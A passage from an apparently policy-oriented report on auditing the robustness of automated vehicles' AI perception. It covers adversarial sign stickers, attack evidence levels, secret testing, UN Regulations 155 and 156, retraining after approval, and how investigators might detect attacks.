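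Testing a whole vehicle is slow, and the vehicle may pass because its map made up for a weak detector. The weakness then appears at a junction with a temporary sign that the map doesn't include. Testing the parts first also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, although this helps less with an end-to-end model, which has few parts to separate.

For the stop-sign claim, the two approaches work best together. The auditor could try thousands of stickers against the detector on a computer, take the 30 most harmful to a closed-loop simulation, and print the five worst for a test track. The auditor would then base the verdict on how the car behaves on the track. The auditor should also test a few randomly chosen stickers at every stage, in case the whole vehicle fails in a way that the detector's score does not predict.

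### Choosing threats without an agreed model

Critics can object that an audit has no firm basis while nobody agrees on what attackers will do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concede much of this, saying that realistic threat models are missing because there are many academic attacks but few real incidents.

They grade the evidence for each attack on a four-level scale. At level I, researchers have attacked the same type of algorithm in a task unrelated to vehicles, such as face detection. At level II, the task is relevant to vehicles, such as classifying traffic signs. At level III, the attack has worked in a vehicle or on a testbed, and at level IV, someone has reported it on the road. Most of the attacks they list are at level II.

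An authority could require tests against every attack at levels III and IV, and ask manufacturers to justify leaving out any at level II. The choice of tests would then at least rest on published evidence rather than private opinion. However, the scale mustn't be used as an excuse to wait, because an attack can appear on the road without passing through the lower levels first.

An auditor can also take threats to test from the manufacturer's risk analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues combine the safety and security analyses in one workflow and start from five known limitations of neural networks, including slow computation and implausible outputs. Their threats include flickering lights that delay perception and objects with unrealistic shapes. An auditor who considered only attacks defined by pixel norms would probably miss both. But a manufacturer that writes the list of threats alone may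 leave out attacks its car handles badly, so the auditor needs the right to add others.

### Secret tests and tuning to the test

Engineers who know the test can prepare the car for it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, publishes its procedures in advance, and manufacturers plan their development around the expected results. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that engineers could tune a system to react to the standard dummies but not to pedestrians with different clothing. If an audit used a published set of stickers, engineers could likewise tune a system to handle those stickers but not others.

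They would therefore keep the audit's tests secret and use attacks the developers did not use in training. Manufacturers can fairly object that they can't check a secret test for the auditor's mistakes. A second authority also couldn't repeat the work, and outsiders would find it harder to notice a lenient auditor.

Much of this conflict disappears if the authority publishes the rules and keeps only the sticker designs secret. Manufacturers would know the claim being tested, the largest permitted sticker, the search time and the pass mark. After the verdict, the auditor would give the manufacturer the stickers that worked and stop using them in tests. Another authority could repeat the test from the confidential records.

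A new set of stickers may be easier or harder than the old one, which would be unfair to whoever is tested on the harder set. The auditor could first compare the sets by testing each on the same reference model. This would reveal large differences in difficulty, though it wouldn't make the sets equally hard for every car.

### Scarce tools

Fernández Llorca and colleagues compared ten software libraries for testing AI security as of December 2023. The largest, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), contained 41 evasion attacks, 11 poisoning attacks and 16 attacks on privacy or the model's secrecy. Many focused on image classification, and only three libraries clearly supported other kinds of data. Public benchmarks, which let an auditor compare a model's results with those of others, were also scarce outside vision.

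An auditor of a lidar detector may therefore have to rebuild an attack from a research paper. If the rebuilt attack has a mistake, the detector will look safer than it is. Sanity checks and trying the attack on a model it is known to defeat help catch such mistakes. The small supply of tools also encourages manufacturers to tune their models to the available attacks, because they can download all 41 and train against them.

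*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports testing complete vehicles. Its platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can run the driving software in simulation, on the car's hardware or in the car itself. It starts from a harmless traffic scene, uses a language model to choose a road user who could become a threat, then adds other vehicles on risky paths. It can also record how often a human driver takes over.

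Liu and colleagues list five compatible commercial models, from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPENG and Luxeed, but do not report how any of them performed. The platform therefore addresses the complaint that no tools exist, but it does not yet provide a standard for judging a car.

### The manufacturer's secrets

White-box access means showing an outsider a model that may have been very expensive to develop, and a leak would also help attackers. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose giving confidential access to a trustworthy, independent third party. Examiners under UN Regulation No. 155 already handle trade secrets on similar terms. The auditor could also run the attacks on the manufacturer's own computers and take away only the results.

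A learned component is harder to audit when a supplier owns the model and won't show it even to the carmaker. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that avoids this problem by introducing perception errors into a simulated vehicle, and it works with any sensors or AI modules. An auditor could delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects and see whether the vehicle still avoids the pedestrian.

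Such a test shows what happens after perception fails, but not how easily an attacker can make it fail. If the car brakes safely in every case, the auditor needs the model's parameters less. If it hits the pedestrian, the manufacturer's claim depends on the detector, so the auditor has a strong reason to insist on white-box access.

### The European recommendations of 2021

Dede and colleagues made broader recommendations in 2021. They suggested repeated checks of models and data, security policies that include suppliers, penetration tests that consider AI, and automatic security tests for each proposed code change. They also suggested red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker.

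Most of these are processes, so an ISO auditor could check them by asking for records. The 2024 proposal adds what the tester should do to the model and record afterwards. The two documents work better together than separately, because a company could follow all the 2021 recommendations and still run weak attacks, or pass one strong technical test and have no plan for testing its next model. Their agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because Ronan Hamon, Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sánchez helped write both.

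Dede and colleagues also call a lack of expertise a major barrier, and recommend teams that combine specialists in cars, machine learning and cybersecurity. That would be a substantial change for authorities such as Italy's, which don't require examiners to know about machine learning. An examiner without that knowledge could receive a complete audit report and not notice that a stronger attack had been less effective than a weaker one.

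Formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically, has been considered premature for automated vehicles because it did not scale to large systems. It may still suit small components. *Tests and audit requirements*, from the French project PRISSMA, suggests requirements and a protocol for formal methods alongside its measures of safety and robustness.

### Methods and pilots since 2025

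In the broadest attempt so far to establish what robustness audits need, Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for auditing frameworks from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the 5,504 ratings. Their comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which is important for vehicles because the manufacturer may have bought the AI model.

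The ratings measure whether practitioners find the requirements relevant and practical. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it isn't known whether an audit based on them would find more weaknesses. The requirements cover AI in general, so the car industry would have to set the size of a permitted sticker.

Better simulation may make whole-vehicle tests cheaper. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) combines a traffic simulator with a model that generates realistic camera images. The platform selects a dangerous but physically possible path for a nearby vehicle, and the end-to-end model under test plans a trajectory from the generated images. The simulator then moves the car along that trajectory, so the plan affects which images the tested model receives next. An auditor would still have to check that the generated images don't themselves cause failures, since the tested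 model might react to an artefact that no real camera would record.

Several bodies are also developing general audit catalogues. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented one for safety-critical AI that covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. The German BSI published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August, according to *A5* (2026) from the security company usd. CEN's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, covers measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. These documents could give examiners a common vocabulary and set of questions, but a test for cars would still need its own attacks and limits.

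Inspectors have begun to try new methods on public roads. On 11 June 2026, the Technical University of Munich sent its research vehicle EDGAR through Berlin traffic for a first trial inspection at Level 4, Ad Hoc News reported. The university worked with Germany's TÜV Association and the Berlin Senate administration. The drive concerned the safety of automated driving and was not an approval procedure. An inspector could use a similar drive to check how the car handles ordinary signs, but tests with altered signs should take place on a closed track.

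## What happens after approval: retraining, monitoring and incidents

If an auditor tests a car's sign detector in March and the manufacturer replaces the model in April, the March result describes software the car no longer runs. A result can also go out of date while the car stays the same, because someone may publish a better attack. UN Regulation No. 155 therefore gives manufacturers duties that continue after approval, and UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. Neither has a specific rule for retrained models.

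### Monitoring and reporting under Regulation No. 155

The manufacturer must continually monitor its vehicles, including those that customers already own. The UNECE regulation requires the manufacturer to be able to detect threats, vulnerabilities and attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. The vehicle must support this monitoring and provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful attacks. The regulation does not specify which data the vehicle should record.

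At least once a year, the manufacturer must report its monitoring results, including any new attacks, to the approval authority or technical service and confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to fix a mitigation that has stopped working. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate.

The yearly confirmation could be useful for learned components, but only if the manufacturer has listed protections for them. A manufacturer that listed adversarial training as protection for its sign detector, for example, has to confirm every year that this protection still works, which it can't honestly do without testing the detector against current attacks.

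The Italian ministry's examples of inadequate monitoring include having no source of information about threats and employing monitoring staff without the right skills. The ministry also expects manufacturers to investigate alerts from outsiders, and suggests social media as one source. A manufacturer that follows this guidance should notice a video of its car ignoring a stop sign with a sticker on it, but staff who have never heard of evasion attacks may still record it as an ordinary error.

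These duties are meant to last until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis UN regulations have for duties after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business. A manufacturer's closure is a particular problem for learned components. If only the manufacturer had the training data, nobody else can properly retrain the detector, and the cars will keep an old model while attacks improve.

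### Software updates under Regulation No. 156

The original 2021 text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies much as it does a CSMS. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, says in *Software updates* that it keeps checking the system after certification with the help of information from the manufacturer. VCA says that in the EU the rules have applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer's updates affect type-approved characteristics after registration.

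The regulation defines software as "digital data and instruction" in an electronic control system. A model's weights (the bulk of its parameters θ) are digital data, so replacing them is a software update even if no line of code changes. For each update, the manufacturer must:

- identify the systems that the update may affect, and which of them have type approval;
- consider whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle;
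- record the purpose of the update and whether it asked for approval;
- confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

The manufacturer must also protect the update against tampering. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This fallback doesn't help if a new model installs correctly but is easier to fool than the old one.

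A vehicle may carry an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The manufacturer has to change that number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars could therefore have the same number but run different model weights, and an inspector would need the manufacturer's register of software versions to tell them apart.

UNECE is still revising these rules. Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026). The corresponding guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), is not mandatory.

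A further proposal would add provisions on software identification and updates to Regulation No. 155 and twelve other regulations. It would also require manufacturers to tell technical services which hardware and software influenced the performance recorded in a test report (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026). An examiner could then match a robustness result to a particular model. The UN working party discussed the proposal in September 2026 and asked for the latest changes to be circulated for its next session.

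### A perception network retrained every month

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its perception network every month on new driving data. Each retraining changes the network's weights but leaves its inputs, outputs and connections the same.

The car remains the same vehicle type under Regulation No. 155, which defines a type by the manufacturer's name for it and the essential aspects of its electronic architecture and external interfaces. However, the manufacturer must still notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's "technical performance with respect to cybersecurity" or the documents required for approval.

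The regulation is better read as covering resistance to altered signs, so the manufacturer should tell the authority if the new model changes that resistance. The manufacturer can't know whether it has changed until it tests the new model. It could argue that its cybersecurity performance is unchanged because its keys, interfaces and access controls are the same, but this is true only if resistance to altered signs isn't part of cybersecurity.

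The approval documents may already determine whether the manufacturer has to report a retrained model. If they contain robustness results for a named version of the detector, the new model makes them out of date and the manufacturer has to give notice. If they describe the system only as a camera that reads signs, they are still accurate after the update. This gives manufacturers a reason to submit vague documents, so authorities should insist on version numbers before granting approval.

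On the best reading, the authority should hear about every retrained perception model, but a new examination isn't required each time. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the car, or it can order a further assessment and test report. Under the Italian criteria, a full examination of a vehicle type takes up to 17 days, so twelve full examinations a year could take 204 days for a single type.

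#### Do the old robustness results still hold?

The manufacturer shouldn't assume that a model retrained with an extra month of data is as robust as the previous version, because robustness depends on the weights. In the earlier lidar experiments, the same detector design resisted false points well after training on one dataset and not at all after training on another. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor also differed widely in how easily corrupted text misled them. Both comparisons involve much larger changes than a month of extra data, so they don't show how much robustness usually changes in a month.

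A manufacturer could reasonably expect two successive models to be similar if it trained them in the same way on mostly the same data. It could check this by running the same audit on several successive models and measuring how much the results vary. Without this check, it can only predict that the old model's audit result will hold for the new one.

Testing a retrained model with the old stickers isn't enough. Suppose an auditor finds 40 stickers that defeat the March model, and the April model resists 35 of them. The April model may be no more secure, because the auditor designed those stickers using the March weights. A new search using the April weights might find another 40. The old stickers are still useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned.

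Each retraining also gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data. If the chance of a successful poisoning were 1% each month, and the months were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year and about 70% over ten years. The 1% is only an illustration, but because the risk accumulates, a manufacturer that checked its data thoroughly before approval has to keep checking it afterwards.

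Retraining is also how the manufacturer repairs a weak detector. If every update had to wait for an examiner, cars would spend longer on the road with weaknesses attackers already know about. The authority could instead agree on limits in advance. For example, the manufacturer might release a model with only a notice to the authority if the architecture is unchanged, the new data has passed agreed checks, and adversarial accuracy after a new white-box search has fallen by no more than one percentage point. Any other model would have to wait for the authority's decision.

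Manufacturers would have a conflict of interest in testing their own updates, but an authority can also obtain a car that is already on sale and test the AI model installed in it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the newer EU rules for automated driving allow regulators to retest production vehicles under a wide range of conditions. A few unannounced tests would give manufacturers a good reason to report their own results honestly.

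### From the laboratory to the road

Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks on a four-level scale, which also makes it easier to see how few incidents have been reported on the road. The table combines examples from their 2024 review with experiments from earlier sections.

| Level | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Attack on a type of algorithm used in vehicles, but in an unrelated task | Evasion attacks on small photographs in ten general classes |
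| II | Attack on a task relevant to vehicles | Graffiti that makes a model misread a sign; poisoning that makes a planner choose a worse route |
| III | Attack shown in a vehicle or on a testbed, under safe conditions | Stop-sign patterns that worked on a commercial car; lidar spoofing against a moving car; a backdoored lane detector on a small vehicle |
| IV | Vulnerability reported in an automated vehicle on the road | A Tesla's crash with a truck, probably without an attacker |

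Fernández Llorca and colleagues define level IV in two ways, as a reported vulnerability affecting a vehicle on the road and as an exploit used on the road. The Tesla crash, their example for this level, fits only the first definition, since they consider its cause probably benign. They place two other incidents, both involving cameras, between levels III and IV and describe them as benign too. Their review therefore contains no known malicious attack at level IV.

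An authority that uses the scale should record accidents and attacks separately. Otherwise it could tell a manufacturer that an attack has reached level IV when the evidence is an ordinary error, or the manufacturer could dismiss the whole level because nobody has proved an attack.

### Conventional compromises of cars on sale

The record for conventional weaknesses is much fuller. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes Miller and Valasek's 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee, which went through the car's infotainment system. Researchers have since found serious weaknesses in the websites and servers that connect to cars, including a flaw in a Subaru web portal that became public in 2025.

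Security researcher Shubham Shah, who had worked on Subaru's system, examined another large carmaker's connected-car systems with Sam Curry in July 2026. *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026) describes the result without naming the carmaker. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports weaknesses, since patched, that also allowed hackers to start the engines. The two accounts may overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as separate cases without checking.

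Other weaknesses can be exploited only at close range. In July 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported a flaw affecting models from brands including Honda, Toyota and Jeep. *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure. Both figures count cars at risk rather than actual break-ins.

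Some of these cases, including the Jeep attack and Shah's work, were demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes. Researchers have also fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. The attacks differ most clearly in how many cars one attacker can reach. A flaw in a server may expose every connected car of a brand, while a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. According to a Swedish university study covered in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026), more than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services.

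### Are attacks on onboard AI rare or just unrecognised?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues' 2024 review and the 2026 cases above include no confirmed malicious attack on a vehicle's onboard AI. One could still have occurred by December 2026, because the review can't cover later incidents and news about locks and engines is little evidence about sign detectors.

One explanation for the thin record is that such attacks are rare. This is plausible, especially for attackers who want money, because a thief can profit from unlocking a car but not from making it miss a stop sign. Physical attacks on AI are also unreliable, as the car-park tests showed, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite evidence that conventional vulnerabilities are more common in practice.

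The other explanation is that attacks happen but look like ordinary errors. When a sticker hides a stop sign, the car's network carries only genuine messages, and the log may contain only a record that the detector found no sign. The attacker can remove the sticker afterwards, and investigators who expect a benign cause have little reason to go back and look for it.

Crash investigations might not reveal the attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that police often stop once they have recorded the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic violations. A deeper investigation may need data from several devices, specialised software and the manufacturer's help. Many investigators have no training in automated driving, and the manufacturer may be reluctant to hand over proprietary data. If the car misses a sign without hitting anything, there may be no investigation.

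How much the missing cases show depends on how often investigators would recognise an attack. If they recognise each one with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that N attacks produce no confirmed case is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If investigators recognise half of all attacks, a record with no confirmed cases makes more than four attacks unlikely (at the 95% confidence level). If they recognise only 1%, there could have been almost 300. Determining whether attacks are rare or just rarely recognised therefore requires an estimate of d, the share of attacks that investigators recognise.

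### Evidence that could settle the question

An authority could use a blind trial to estimate d, the probability that investigators recognize an attack. Testers would stage attacks on a closed track, collect ordinary errors from the same cars, and give investigators the logs without saying which came from attacks. If the investigators did no better than guessing, the lack of confirmed attacks on public roads would be very weak evidence that attacks are rare. The trial would also show which additional data helped investigators most.

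Sensor recordings would probably help incident investigations a great deal, but they take up a lot of space. Eight cameras with two million pixels each, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, produce about 1.4 gigabytes of uncompressed data per second. A car could keep only the last 30 seconds and save them after a collision, hard braking or a disagreement between the camera and the map. But it would lose the evidence if it drove through a junction without detecting anything wrong. Compression saves space but might remove faint details that affected the model, although a large printed pattern should survive.

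Investigators also need the exact model that was in the car. They could then run the saved images through it and compare its response to the suspicious sticker with its response to a plain one of the same size. Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to keep information that identifies each software version, including data for checking its integrity. A checksum can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted model from a checksum. A manufacturer that retrains every month should therefore keep all the old weights, and enough of the training records to look for poisoning.

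Data from the whole fleet could reveal attacks that data from a single car would not. Suppose 1,000 automated vehicles pass a stop sign each day and normally miss it once in 10,000 passes, or about once every ten days. If the fleet suddenly starts missing it five times a day, something has probably changed at that junction. The cause might be a sticker, a broken street lamp or a new branch in front of the sign, so someone has to inspect the site. If the misses begin at many junctions on the day of an update, the new model is a more likely cause.

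To make this comparison, manufacturers would have to count successful detections as well as failures. They could include both in their yearly cybersecurity reports, and later in the in-service reports under UN Regulation No. 185. Under Regulation No. 155, manufacturers send the yearly reports to the authority or technical service, but nobody has to publish them. Authorities could still pool the figures, which would help if an attacker used the same sticker against several brands and each manufacturer saw too few failures to become suspicious.
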